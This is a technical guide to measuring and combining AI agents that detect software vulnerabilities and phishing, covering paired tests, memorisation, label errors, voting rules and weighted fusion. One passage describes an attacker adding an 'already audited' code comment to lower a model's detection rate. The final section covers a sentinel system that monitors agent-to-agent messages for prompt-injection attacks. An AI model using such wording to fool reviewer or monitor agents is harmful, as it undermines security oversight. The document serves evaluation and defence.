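*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for the same two models on 200 PrimeVul pairs. One agent reads the function, can search the rest of the program's code, and lists statements that an attacker might exploit. A second agent examines each statement, and the system flags the function if this agent confirms at least one. Recall and false-alarm rates can be calculated from the paper's counts of the four outcomes.

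| Model (reasoning effort) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference (points) | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 93.5% | 54.0% | 39.5 | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 88.5% | 52.0% | 36.5 | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (high) | 83.5% | 60.5% | 23.0 | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 58.5% | 37.0% | 21.5 | 26.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 (medium) | 41.5% | 23.0% | 18.5 | 23.5% |

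All five agents are well above the chance line. DeepSeek's recall is 25 points higher than Sonnet's, but the two are almost equally far above the line, so most of that difference comes from DeepSeek flagging more code.

This is a clear improvement on earlier results. Ding and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on PrimeVul's pairs. *Let the Trial Begin* (2025) proposed a courtroom-like system in which four agents play a security researcher, the code's author, a moderator and a review board. Pinzger and colleagues report that this system, running on GPT-4o, got 18.6% of pairs right, and their figures imply that its recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by at most about 7 points. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on their largest set, showing them only the function itself, and the best net score was 22 points. It is unclear how much of Opus 5.5's lead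 is due to the model and how much to the access to surrounding code and the second check.

Even the best system flagged more than half of the patched functions. Pinzger and colleagues calculate that if 3% of functions were vulnerable and the system's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 5% of the functions it flagged would be vulnerable, so a developer would have to inspect about 20 flagged functions to find each vulnerable one.

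### Models may remember the flaw

Public benchmarks consist of published vulnerabilities, and a model's training data may include descriptions of them. Rajan found a sign that the newer models recall the published flaws, so their scores could overstate how well they would do on unknown ones.

Most of the vulnerabilities that Pinzger and colleagues tested date from 2021 and 2022, before the training cutoff of every model they used. They hid the vulnerability's catalogue entry, the fix and the version history from the agents. They also argue that the models do not simply recall the fix, because the models flagged so many patched functions. This is reasonable, but the models could still be recalling the flaw. A model that associates a function's name with a well-known vulnerability might flag any version of the function, including the patched one.

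Memory can therefore distort a paired test in two directions. If a model remembers the corrected code, it can get pairs right without any analysis. If it remembers only that the function was once vulnerable, its recall and false-alarm rate both rise, and a test on vulnerable code alone would show this as an improvement.

### Clues other than the flaw

Rajan also ran a side-by-side test, in which the model sees both versions at once and has to pick the vulnerable one. This is easier than judging each version separately, because the model can compare the two without deciding how suspicious code must be to count as vulnerable.

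The right baseline for this test is also much higher than 50%. Fixes usually add code, so Rajan compared the models with a rule that always picks the shorter version as the vulnerable one. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's set, the patched version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a model that picked correctly in 80% of those pairs would have done worse than this rule.

One way to remove this clue is to use pairs of nearly equal length. Cichoń and Dmitruk did so in a related experiment, where they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the models' internal activity. On 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%, the probe typically ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious in 78% of cases. Ranking pairs by the written verdicts of six small models gave 50–57% on the full set. The models' internal activity thus contained information about the label that their answers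 did not reflect. However, on 125 pairs where the fix had removed code, the probe was typically right in only 55% of cases, so it seems to have learned mainly to recognise added code.

A side-by-side score also says little about everyday use, since a reviewer looking for unknown flaws has no patched version to compare with.

Words in the code can also influence the verdict. Rajan measured the effect of adding a comment that said the code had already been audited, which an attacker could easily do without changing how the program behaves. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) investigates similar influences with eight models, using PrimeVul's pairs and CleanVul, a dataset that contains only vulnerable code. The pairs are more informative here because CleanVul can be used to measure only recall, not false alarms. Suppose a comment lowers recall from 80% to 60%. If the false-alarm rate also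 falls by 20 points, the model flags less code overall but is as far above the chance line as before. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, the comment has made the model worse at detecting flaws.

### Running a paired test

A team can build test pairs for its own agents from its past security fixes by taking each affected function before and after the fix. It should avoid fixes that changed many functions, since some of those changes probably had nothing to do with the flaw. Ding and colleagues counted a function as vulnerable if it was the only one the fix changed, or if the vulnerability's official description identified it. The team should give the agent each version in a separate session, without the description of the fix, so that the agent cannot compare the two or read the answer.

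The team should then run each agent alone on both versions before combining any verdicts. If it measures only the ensemble, it will not know which agents can tell the versions apart and which only add flags.

A small test can easily produce a gap by luck. Pairs with two identical verdicts do not affect the gap, and if an agent cannot tell the versions apart, each remaining pair is as likely to be reversed as correct. This is the same as tossing a coin for each of them. As a rough guide, the gap is larger than luck would explain if:

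correct pairs − reversed pairs > 2 × √(correct pairs + reversed pairs)

Opus 5.5 at its highest setting had 84 correct and 5 reversed pairs, a difference of 79. Chance would rarely produce a difference above 19. An agent with 12 correct and 8 reversed pairs has a difference of only 4, well below the 9 that chance could produce. Comparing two agents takes more data. Cichoń and Dmitruk warn that on 200 pairs, a difference of three percentage points in correct pairs between two models is noise.

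Next, the team should calculate the F1 that flagging everything would get on the same test set and report it beside every result. If an agent's F1 is below that baseline, it is no evidence of skill. A higher F1 is better evidence, but the team still needs the net score to see how far the agent is from the chance line.

To check for memorised cases, the team can compare the net score on flaws published before the model's training cutoff with the score on those published afterwards. A much lower score on the newer flaws would suggest that memorisation raised the score on the older ones, although the newer flaws might also just be harder. Flaws that the team found and fixed in private code are also useful because the model is unlikely to have read about them. If an agent's explanation cites a catalogue number or describes details that are not in the code it was given, the agent is probably remembering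 the flaw.

### Wrong labels

The results depend on accurate labels, which many datasets lack. A common method is to label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but developers often tidy up other code in the same change. When Ding and colleagues had people check samples of 50 functions, only 24% of the "vulnerable" labels in one widely used dataset were correct. In PrimeVul, 86% were correct under one of its two labelling rules and 92% under the other. Quan and colleagues used language models to clean up PyVul's labels, then checked the labels by hand.

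In a much larger audit, *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) had agents try to trigger the supposed flaw in the old version of each program, then repeat the attempt on the fixed version. Of 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, the audit confirmed 57.2% and corrected the labels of 19.0%. Almost all the rest remained undecided, because a failed attack does not prove that code is safe. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample without knowing the agents' decisions and agreed with more than 90% of the corrections.

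If a supposedly vulnerable function was harmless all along, both halves of the pair are harmless, and a perfect detector would flag neither. The pair would still count as a failure. Suppose that a share *w* of the pairs is like this, and that the agent flags both halves of such pairs equally often. Then:

measured gap = (1 − *w*) × true gap

With 19% wrong labels, a detector that is actually 40 points above the chance line would appear about 32 points above it. Wrong labels can therefore make a good detector look mediocre, but they probably don't explain MultiVer's result, because nearly all the labels would have to be wrong to reduce a large gap to nothing.

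The label on the patched function can be wrong too, if the function contains another flaw that nobody has reported. Opus 5.5 at its highest setting flagged 108 of the 200 patched functions. Pinzger and colleagues also scored the pairs by a more lenient rule, which counts a flag on a patched function as a false alarm only if the explanation describes the flaw that the patch removed. By that rule, the share of correct pairs rose from 42.0% to 75.5%. At least 59 of the 108 flags must therefore have been about something other than the removed flaw. Some of these may have been real flaws, but nobody checked.

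### Missing context and ordinary code

A single function may not contain enough information for a verdict. For example, whether it is safe to copy some data can depend on a check in another file. Quan and colleagues note that detectors based on machine learning often cannot reach the context they need. PrimeVul's labelling rules avoid some of these cases, but Quan and colleagues point out that this restricts the dataset to flaws within a single function. A good score on its pairs is weak evidence that an agent can find flaws involving several parts of a program. Agents that can search the whole program, like those of Pinzger and colleagues, need a test set that includes such flaws.

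Paired tests are also harder than most real reviews. Most of the code a team scans has never had a known flaw and does nothing dangerous, so it should be easier to dismiss than a function that has just been patched. In older results from Ding and colleagues, StarCoder2 flagged 10.5% of the vulnerable functions in the pairs and 9.4% of the patched ones after training on PrimeVul, which is close to chance. But it classified about 97% of the full test set correctly. Because that set consists mostly of ordinary functions, the model can have flagged at most about 3% of the harmless ones.

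A detector can therefore score near chance on pairs and still be of some use in deciding which parts of a program to examine first. But it could not determine whether a suspicious function is actually flawed, and it would probably keep flagging the function after the fix. MultiVer might also have a lower false-alarm rate on ordinary Python code than on patched functions, but Rajan's test set included no ordinary code.

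A team that plans to scan whole programs should therefore add a random sample of its ordinary functions to the test and report a separate false-alarm rate for them. That rate better predicts how many reviews the team should expect. Pinzger and colleagues calculate a precision of 5% for Opus 5.5, but they assume that it would flag ordinary functions as often as patched ones, so the true figure may be higher. They plan to test the system on unpaired functions next.

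## Choose how many agents must agree

Once a team knows each agent's recall and false-alarm rate, it can estimate the same rates for a vote among the agents. The calculation is simplest if all the agents have the same rates and err independently. Real agents often err on the same items, which reduces the benefit of voting, but the simple case shows which vote thresholds are worth testing.

### The binomial formula

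Suppose each of five agents flags an item with probability *q*, whatever the others do. The probability that two particular agents flag it and the other three do not is *q*² × (1 − *q*)³. There are 10 ways to pick two agents out of five, so the probability of exactly two flags is 10 × *q*² × (1 − *q*)³. For *n* agents and *j* flags, the general form is:

P(exactly *j* flags) = C(*n*, *j*) × *q*ʲ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

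Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* agents out of *n*. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, the probability that the ensemble flags the item is the sum of these terms from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*. For a real threat, *q* is one agent's recall and the sum is the ensemble's recall. For a harmless item, they are the corresponding false-alarm rates.

The table shows results for five agents, each with a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. The last column assumes a base rate of 1% and compares each rule with the one in the row above, except the first rule, which it compares with flagging nothing.

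| Votes required | Recall | False-alarm rate | Extra false alarms per extra threat found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.078 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.337 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.683 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.913 | 0.081 | 31 |
| 1 of 5 (union) | 0.990 | 0.410 | 423 |
| One agent alone | 0.600 | 0.100 | |

Requiring two votes instead of relying on a single agent raises recall from 0.6 to 0.913 and lowers the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.081. Requiring a majority also improves both, though it mostly reduces false alarms. These thresholds work because threats receive three flags on average and harmless items only half a flag, so requiring two or three flags separates most threats from most harmless items. The other thresholds reduce one type of error but increase the other.

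In 1,000 functions of which 10 are vulnerable, one agent would find 6 of the vulnerable functions and raise 99 false alarms. Requiring at least two of five agents to agree would find about 9 and raise about 81 false alarms. Union voting would find nearly all 10 but raise about 405 false alarms.

The last column relates the threshold to how bad each error is. Lowering the threshold from three votes to two adds the items that exactly two agents flagged, which are 23.0% of the threats and 7.3% of the harmless items. With 99 harmless items for every threat, that adds about 31 false alarms per extra threat caught. A team that considers a miss as bad as 45 false alarms should therefore require two votes. It should use union voting only if it considers a miss worse than about 423 false alarms.

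A team with labelled test items can choose the threshold without the formula. It can count how many agents flag each item, work out recall and the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and pick the one at which missed detections and false alarms together do the least harm on average. This also works when the agents are not independent.

### When a vote lowers recall or changes nothing

As the number of independent agents grows, the share that flags a threat approaches their recall, and the share that flags a harmless item approaches their false-alarm rate. If the voting threshold lies between these two rates, adding agents pushes both missed detections and false alarms towards zero. If it lies outside them, adding agents makes one of these errors more common.

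Majority voting sets the threshold at one half, which can be too high. If each agent has a recall of only 0.4, a majority of five has a recall of 0.32, and a majority of 25 has about 0.15. Adding agents makes the ensemble miss more threats because most agents miss the typical threat. The false-alarm rate also falls, from 0.1 to 0.009 with five agents, so majority voting may still be worthwhile for a team short of reviewers. But a team that wants to catch more threats should lower the threshold. Requiring two of five such agents to agree would give a recall of 0.66 and a false-alarm rate of 0.08, both better than a single agent's.

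No threshold helps independent agents on the chance line, because their *q* is the same for threats and harmless items and the formula therefore gives the same result for both. If both rates are 0.4, majority voting lowers both to 0.32 and union voting raises both to 0.92. MultiVer moved along the line in this way when it changed from weighted to union voting.

Majority voting can still help when agents are only slightly better than chance, provided they are independent. If five such agents each have a recall of 0.55 and a false-alarm rate of 0.45, a majority vote would have a recall of 0.593 and a false-alarm rate of 0.407, widening the gap between the two rates from 10 percentage points to about 19.

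### Ten open models on Linux kernel code

In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, Zibaeirad and Vieira tried vote thresholds from 30% to 80% on DVDR-LLM, their ensemble of ten open models. The models, from the CodeLlama, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The paper reports that the ensemble was 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate than its average member and improved recall most on flaws spread over several files.

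The test code comes from *VulnLLMEval* (2024), an earlier benchmark by the same researchers. It contains 307 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel's history, each with the code before and after the fix. The models answered two kinds of yes-or-no question about each version. One kind included only the code, and the other also included the flaw's catalogue number and type.

For a threshold of 70%, the paper gives counts of correct answers rather than rates. When the ensemble saw only the code, it was right about 179 of the vulnerable versions and 136 of the patched ones. Dividing 179 by 307 gives a recall of 58.3%. The ensemble wrongly flagged 171 patched versions, which gives a false-alarm rate of 55.7%. The divisor of 307 is right because the average counts for the ten single models, divided by 307, match the accuracies in *VulnLLMEval* to two decimal places.

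| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single model, code only | 66.5% | 66.8% | −0.3 |
| 7 of 10 votes, code only | 58.3% | 55.7% | +2.6 |
| Average single model, flaw named | 57.9% | 59.9% | −2.0 |
| 7 of 10 votes, flaw named | 34.9% | 39.7% | −4.9 |

With 307 pairs, each of the ensemble's differences has a standard error of up to about 4 points, so neither difference is clear evidence of skill. The single models did no better, ranging from 2.9 points below the chance line to 4.2 above it when they saw only the code. When the question named the flaw, all ten were slightly below the line. The strict threshold made the ensemble flag less code than its average member but did not make the flags more informative.

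For one flaw in the kernel's ext4 file system, no voting threshold would judge both the vulnerable and patched versions correctly. Only two of the ten models flagged the vulnerable version, while eight flagged the patched one. A threshold of one or two votes would flag both versions, three to eight would flag only the patched one, and nine or ten would flag neither.

The reported gain of 10 to 12 points comes from the questions that named the flaw, at a different threshold (60%). Zibaeirad and Vieira split these results by the complexity of the code. False-alarm rates can be calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall figures.

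| 6 of 10 votes, flaw named | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file, one function | 58.3% | 38.0% | +20.4 |
| One file, several functions | 65.2% | 41.3% | +23.9 |
| Several files | 82.1% | 62.1% | +20.0 |

At face value, this ensemble did much better than chance, but its advantage was no larger on more complex flaws. Recall was 24 points higher on flaws spread over several files than on those in a single function, but the false-alarm rate was also 24 points higher.

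One reason to doubt the result is that Zibaeirad and Vieira chose the 60% threshold after comparing the accuracy of all six thresholds on the same pairs. The score is therefore partly a result of picking the threshold that happened to do well on those pairs. A fair test would choose the threshold on one set of pairs and report the result on another.

The published rates are also consistent only with 108, 46 and 95 pairs, or 249 in total. The paper compares the ensemble with single models that were scored on all 307 pairs (141, 53 and 113), so the ensemble and the single models were not tested on the same set.

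The results at the two thresholds are also hard to reconcile. For the same kind of question, the ensemble was 5 points below the chance line when seven votes were required and about 21 points above it when six were. Lowering the threshold from seven to six only adds the items with exactly six votes. Either these items were far more likely to be vulnerable than those with seven or more votes, or the ensemble did unusually badly on the 58 missing pairs. Under either explanation, another team has no reason to expect 60% to be a good threshold for its own code.

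A smaller discrepancy is the models' temperature, which *VulnLLMEval* gives as 0 and the later paper gives as 0.7. The single-model results in the two papers are identical, so at least one of the reported temperatures is probably wrong.

Newer models produce more accurate verdicts to combine. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested several on 78 vulnerable and 72 harmless code samples. Codex 5.3 had a recall of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 90% and 28%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 91% and 36%. If these three made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have a recall of about 96% and a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Recall would be much higher than with Codex alone, with slightly more false alarms. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because every model in the test wrongly flagged some of the same harmless samples.

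### Majority voting on phishing sites

*CLASP* (Trad and Chehab, 2025) illustrates the first limit. It tested three agents on 1,016 phishing sites and 1,110 legitimate ones. One agent reads a site's URL, one looks at a screenshot and one reads the HTML. All three use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate |
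|---|---|---|
| URL agent | 71.7% | 12.5% |
| Screenshot agent | 45.7% | 5.5% |
| HTML agent | 48.3% | 1.5% |
| Majority (2 of 3) | 56.3% | 1.8% |
| Union (any agent) | 84.7% | 17.7% |

Majority voting missed many more phishing sites than the URL agent alone. Two of the three agents each caught fewer than half of the phishing sites, so the others often outvoted the URL agent when it correctly flagged one.

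Trad and Chehab treat this as a failure of majority voting, but the majority also reduced false alarms from 12.5% to 1.8%. Whether that reduction is worth the lost recall depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, moving from majority to union voting adds about 55 false alarms for each extra phishing site caught. Union voting is the better choice for a team that considers one miss worse than 55 false alarms. Otherwise, majority voting is better. The URL agent alone is never the best of the three on these two errors, although it is by far the cheapest to run.

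*CLASP* applies the union rule in sequence. The URL agent checks every site, the screenshot agent checks only sites that the URL agent did not flag, and the HTML agent checks only sites that neither flagged. One flag decides the verdict, so stopping at the first flag gives the same result as running all three agents. This reduced the cost from $4.75 to $3.18 per 1,000 sites, mainly by avoiding calls to the HTML agent, which accounts for nearly all of the expense.

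The saving would be smaller in ordinary use. Almost half of the test sites were phishing sites, and the first two agents flagged many of them. At least 82% of legitimate sites would reach the HTML agent, so traffic with few phishing sites would cost about $4 per 1,000 sites. A majority vote of three agents can also stop early if the first two agree. Trad and Chehab always ran all three, so their reported cost for the majority vote is higher than it needs to be.

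Trad and Chehab (2024) tested majority voting with older models in *To Ensemble or Not*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, PaLM 2 and LLaMA 2 to classify 1,000 web addresses, half of them phishing. They gave each model three prompts, with no examples, one example and two examples. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with 94.6% on its best prompt, while LLaMA 2 reached at most 83.0%. A majority vote of all five models did not beat GPT-4 alone on any prompt.

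When the strongest and weakest models were left out, a majority vote of the remaining three did better than any of them alone. Voting across three prompts for a single model matched or beat that model's best prompt for every model except GPT-3.5, which was right 87.9% of the time with one example but only about 85.5% with either of the other prompts. Trad and Chehab conclude that voting helps when the members are about equally good. This is plausible, but they picked the three models after seeing the results and compared the vote only with those three. A team with access to GPT-4 would still need to know whether the vote did better than GPT-4 alone.

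They also tested only a majority threshold, although a lower one might have suited these models better. If the published F1 scores are for the phishing class, as is usual, GPT-4 on its best prompt caught about 89% of phishing addresses, with a false-alarm rate of at most about 2%. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 had similarly low false-alarm rates and caught about 76% and 67%. Nearly all of their mistakes were therefore misses. Requiring only one or two of the five votes could have caught more phishing addresses, probably with few extra false alarms.

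### Repeated runs of one model

When the votes come from repeated runs of one model, each run may be very unlikely to find a difficult flaw. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand in ksmbd, a file-sharing server in the Linux kernel. The flaw is a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory after releasing it. Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of code and ran the same request 100 times.

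The model reported the flaw in 8 runs and found no bug in 66. Heelan counts the remaining 28 reports as false positives. These figures add up to 102 rather than 100, so either one of them is slightly wrong or some runs contained more than one report. Either way, a majority rule would have discarded the flaw, because only 8% of the runs found it.

If each run has an 8% chance of finding a flaw, the formula shows that five runs have a 34% chance of finding it under union voting but only a 0.5% chance under majority voting. Under union voting, it takes 36 runs to reach a 95% chance. Union voting also produces more false reports, about 3.5 for every correct one in Heelan's test. Requiring two or three votes might have removed many of them, but only if different runs made different false reports, and Heelan's counts do not show whether they did.

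Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines of code and ran it another 100 times. Only one run found the original flaw. Heelan also noticed a report of a similar flaw in the code that logs users off. Heelan had not known about this second flaw, which became CVE-2025-37899. Heelan estimated about one useful report for every 50 useless ones. Majority voting would have removed the useless reports, but also the reports of both flaws.

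#### Some flaws are easier to find than others

Average recall can hide large differences in how often agents find each flaw. *PROBE* (2026) recorded how often each finding recurred in ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and five of Muse Spark 1.3. A binomial model that gave every finding the same probability did not fit either set of runs. The models kept reporting a stable core of findings, but also kept producing rare new ones.

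Suppose a model always finds half of the flaws and finds each of the others in one run out of five. Its average recall is 0.6, the same as for the agents in the first table. But a majority vote of five runs would have a recall of 0.53, compared with 0.68 for those agents, and a union of five would have 0.84, compared with 0.99. The majority vote does worse than a single run, even though average recall is above one half, because it discards nearly all of the difficult flaws and can't improve on the easy ones, which every run already finds.

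A model may also raise false alarms on some harmless code more often than on the rest. If it flags the same piece in every run, requiring every run to agree will not remove the false alarm.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, a majority rule would have worked fairly well. The benchmark ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on small JavaScript programs and compared their findings with those of Snyk's scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 80 appeared in only one run and 24 in two. Keeping only findings that appeared in at least three of the five runs would therefore have removed 65% of the unmatched findings and at most 15% of the matched ones.

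The benefit of voting depended on the configuration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on medium effort produced 60 unmatched findings, 37 of which appeared in only one run, so a vote would have shortened its list considerably. Claude Opus 4.6 on medium effort produced only 5, and each appeared in at least two runs.

Agreement between runs did not guarantee that a finding was right. In one program, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and never sent it to a database. In another program, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw and were probably right, although Snyk's scanner had missed it. A vote would accept both findings. The second case also suggests that some findings that did not match Snyk's were real, so removing them does not always improve the results.

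Models detect flaws in larger, well-reviewed programs less consistently. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) used 95 vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI system in projects such as OpenSSL and curl. The researchers ran ten small or inexpensive models four times on each vulnerability, with and without a generated summary of the program. They told the models which files to examine but not what was wrong with them.

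Of the flaws a model found in at least one of its four runs, 62% were missed in at least one other run. Requiring all four runs to agree would therefore have discarded most of the flaws the models found. A union of the four runs found about 12 to 20 more flaws per model than a single run. The benchmark measures only recall, because nobody checked the findings that didn't match a known flaw. But the models produced 3.4 to 4.1 distinct findings for each known flaw they found, which gives an idea of the extra review work.

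A majority rule therefore works best for flaws that a model finds easily, and worst for the difficult ones that would make a team want repeated runs. For difficult flaws, setting a low threshold for agreement and then checking each finding separately is more promising.

#### What more runs can add

Each extra run adds fewer new findings than the one before. *The History Is the Detector* describes a scanner that uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious places in a program, then asks a language model to judge each one. In ten runs on an old version of Pillow, a Python library for images, with GPT-5 mini as the model, single runs reported between 125 and 147 findings. Union voting over all ten would have reported 243, and unanimity only 56. On average, three runs together found 76% of the 243, and five runs found 86%.

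The old version contained 21 vulnerabilities that the project later disclosed, but the rules passed only five of them to the model. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four. If the average was also one per run, the runs made ten detections in total, so at most one of the four flaws could have received the six votes needed for a majority. More runs could not have recovered the other 16, because the model never judged them.

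A team can often buy several runs of a weaker model for the price of one run of a stronger model. One run cost about $161 with GPT-5 mini and about $900 with GPT-5.5. A single GPT-5 mini run covered 78% of the findings GPT-5.5 reported, and ten runs together covered 97–99% of the findings from each of three stronger models. The developers did not test whether these findings were real, so the comparison shows only that the models reported mostly the same things.

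Runs of different models can find more flaws than repeated runs of one model. In *HoF-Bench*, four runs of the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one run from each of the four best models found 68 on average. Simecek and colleagues also divided twelve runs among three inexpensive models and found 70 flaws for $66, while the four Luna runs cost $128.

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* reports a much larger saving. The study ran 50 models ten times each on 50 published flaws. The target was at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more of the flaws. Reaching it cost $41 with repeated runs of the strongest model and less than $1 with a mixture of cheap models. The benchmark contains only flaws that models had found in some runs and missed in others, so it favours repetition and mixing, which would help less on flaws that no model can find.

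#### Making each run more reliable

Improving a single run can matter more than the voting rule. In *slice*, a follow-up to Heelan's test, noperator looked for the same ksmbd flaw with a program that first searches for places where the code might use memory after releasing it. The search found 217 candidates. GPT-5 mini discarded all but about 9, and GPT-5 examined the rest in detail. This process found the flaw in all ten runs, at an average cost of $3.35 each.

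With results this stable, any threshold up to unanimity would keep the flaw. A threshold of two votes would also remove the only other finding, which appeared in one run and which noperator had not yet checked. But noperator used newer models than Heelan and adjusted the search until it included a flaw whose location was already known. A search for unknown flaws can't be adjusted this way, so its results could vary much more from run to run.

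## Weight agents of unequal strength, or let the best one decide

A vote count gives every agent the same influence. This makes sense for repeated runs of one model, but less sense when one agent catches 84% of attacks and another only 26%. The alternative is to weight each verdict by how strongly it indicates a threat. In some groups, the best weights leave the weaker agents unable to change any decision, so the best agent could decide alone with the same results.

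### What a verdict is worth

An agent with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* flags a share *r* of the threats and a share *f* of the harmless items. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that an item is a threat by *r* / *f*, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*). With a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a flag multiplies the odds by 6, and the absence of one multiplies them by about 0.44.

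If the agents err independently, the team can start from the odds of the base rate and multiply by one factor per agent. It should flag the item if the result is at least C_FA / C_miss, which is the earlier single-item cut-off expressed as odds. Natural logarithms (ln) turn this multiplication into a weighted vote:

- Each flag adds ln(*r* / *f*).
- Each silence adds ln((1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)).
- The ensemble flags the item if the sum is at least ln((C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − base rate) / base rate).

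If half of the items are threats and both errors cost the same, the cut-off is zero. An agent on the chance line adds zero whatever its verdict. If all agents have the same two rates, only the number of flags matters, so the rule becomes *k*-of-*n* voting.

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived this rule for networks of sensors. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, had already studied groups of people who share a goal but differ in ability, describing each person by a single probability *p* of being right. According to *Ranking of weighted majority rules*, Nitzan and Paroush proved that the best rule is always a weighted majority with weights of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This is the special case of the formula in which an agent is equally reliable on threats and harmless items.

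*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) proves that combining two equally good, independent detectors cannot reduce both missed detections and false alarms compared with using one, whereas combining three or more can. In one example, four detectors each have a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Requiring at least two of them to flag a case gives a recall of 99.95% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

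A team that cannot put numbers on the harm from missed threats and false alarms can still use the weights. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes the usual alternative, which is to set the highest tolerable false-alarm rate and choose the cut-off that catches the most threats without exceeding that rate.

### Why accuracy and stated confidence make poor weights

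Accuracy combines the missed-detection and false-alarm rates into one number, so it can obscure whether an agent is better at catching threats or at avoiding false alarms. Suppose three independent agents examine a set of items, half of which are threats, and a missed detection is as harmful as a false alarm.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Flag adds | Silence adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
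| Agent A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 74% | +3.22 | −0.67 |
| Agents B and C (each) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 75% | +1.25 | −0.98 |

The three agents are almost equally accurate, so weighting them by accuracy gives the same result as a majority vote. If only A flags an item, B and C outvote it. But A rarely flags anything harmless, so its flag is strong evidence. With the log-likelihood weights, the sum is 3.22 − 0.98 − 0.98 = +1.26, and the ensemble flags the item. It also flags items that both B and C flag, but not those that only B or only C flags. Recall rises from 70.0% under majority voting to 74.5%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 4.6% to 5.9%.

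If votes are weighted by stated confidence, an agent that reports 95% confidence in every verdict gets a large weight whether or not it is accurate. This also affects schemes such as MultiVer's, which multiplies fixed weights by stated confidence. Stated confidence may still be useful, since a yes-or-no verdict leaves out information. In the example of four detectors, Thomopoulos and colleagues calculated that passing on raw measurements instead of yes-or-no verdicts would cut the false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 0.1%, with slightly higher recall. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) points out that the Chair–Varshney rule is optimal only for the information that the verdicts retain.

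A team can use an agent's stated confidence without assuming it is accurate by treating each confidence level as a separate verdict. If an agent answers "attack, low confidence" for 10% of attacks and 8% of harmless messages, that answer should add only ln(10 / 8), or about 0.22, to the combined score, even if the agent's explanation sounds alarming.

### When the best agent should decide alone

An agent that is right 90% of the time, on threats and harmless items alike, has a weight of 2.20. Two agents that are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can't overrule it, but three such agents can, with a combined weight of 2.54. *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* calls letting one member decide for the group the "expert rule" and works out the conditions under which it is optimal.

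Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, provide data for a realistic case. Their system monitors the messages that AI agents send each other in a shared conversation. It has three detectors:

- Four text patterns, called rules here, match phrases typical of attacks.
- A behavioural check looks for bursts of messages, repeated probing and abnormal message lengths.
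- A language model gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1 for each of five types of attack. It flags the message if the score for prompt injection is at least 0.70 or any other score is at least 0.50.

Gosmar and Dahl tested two small models that run on a laptop, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B. The test set has 500 attacks and 500 benign messages, all written by another model, Grok 4.7. Many of the benign messages deliberately quote attack phrases or discuss security flaws. The rules had a recall of 0.26 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, while Gemma had a recall of 0.838 and a false-alarm rate of 0.114.

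Under the formula, the rules add 0.96 to the sum when they flag a message and subtract 0.20 when they don't. Gemma adds 1.99 when it flags a message and subtracts 1.70 when it doesn't. If only the rules flag a message, the sum is −0.74, and if only Gemma does, the sum is positive. So when missed detections and false alarms count equally and the classes are balanced, the combined verdict always matches Gemma's.

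The best rule depends on the base rate and on C_miss / C_FA, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. The table gives the range of this ratio for which each rule is best if the two detectors are independent.

| Best rule | Half of messages are attacks | 1% of messages are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | below 0.05 | below 5 |
| Flag if both do | 0.05 to 0.17 | 5 to 16 |
| Gemma decides alone | 0.17 to 2.1 | 16 to 208 |
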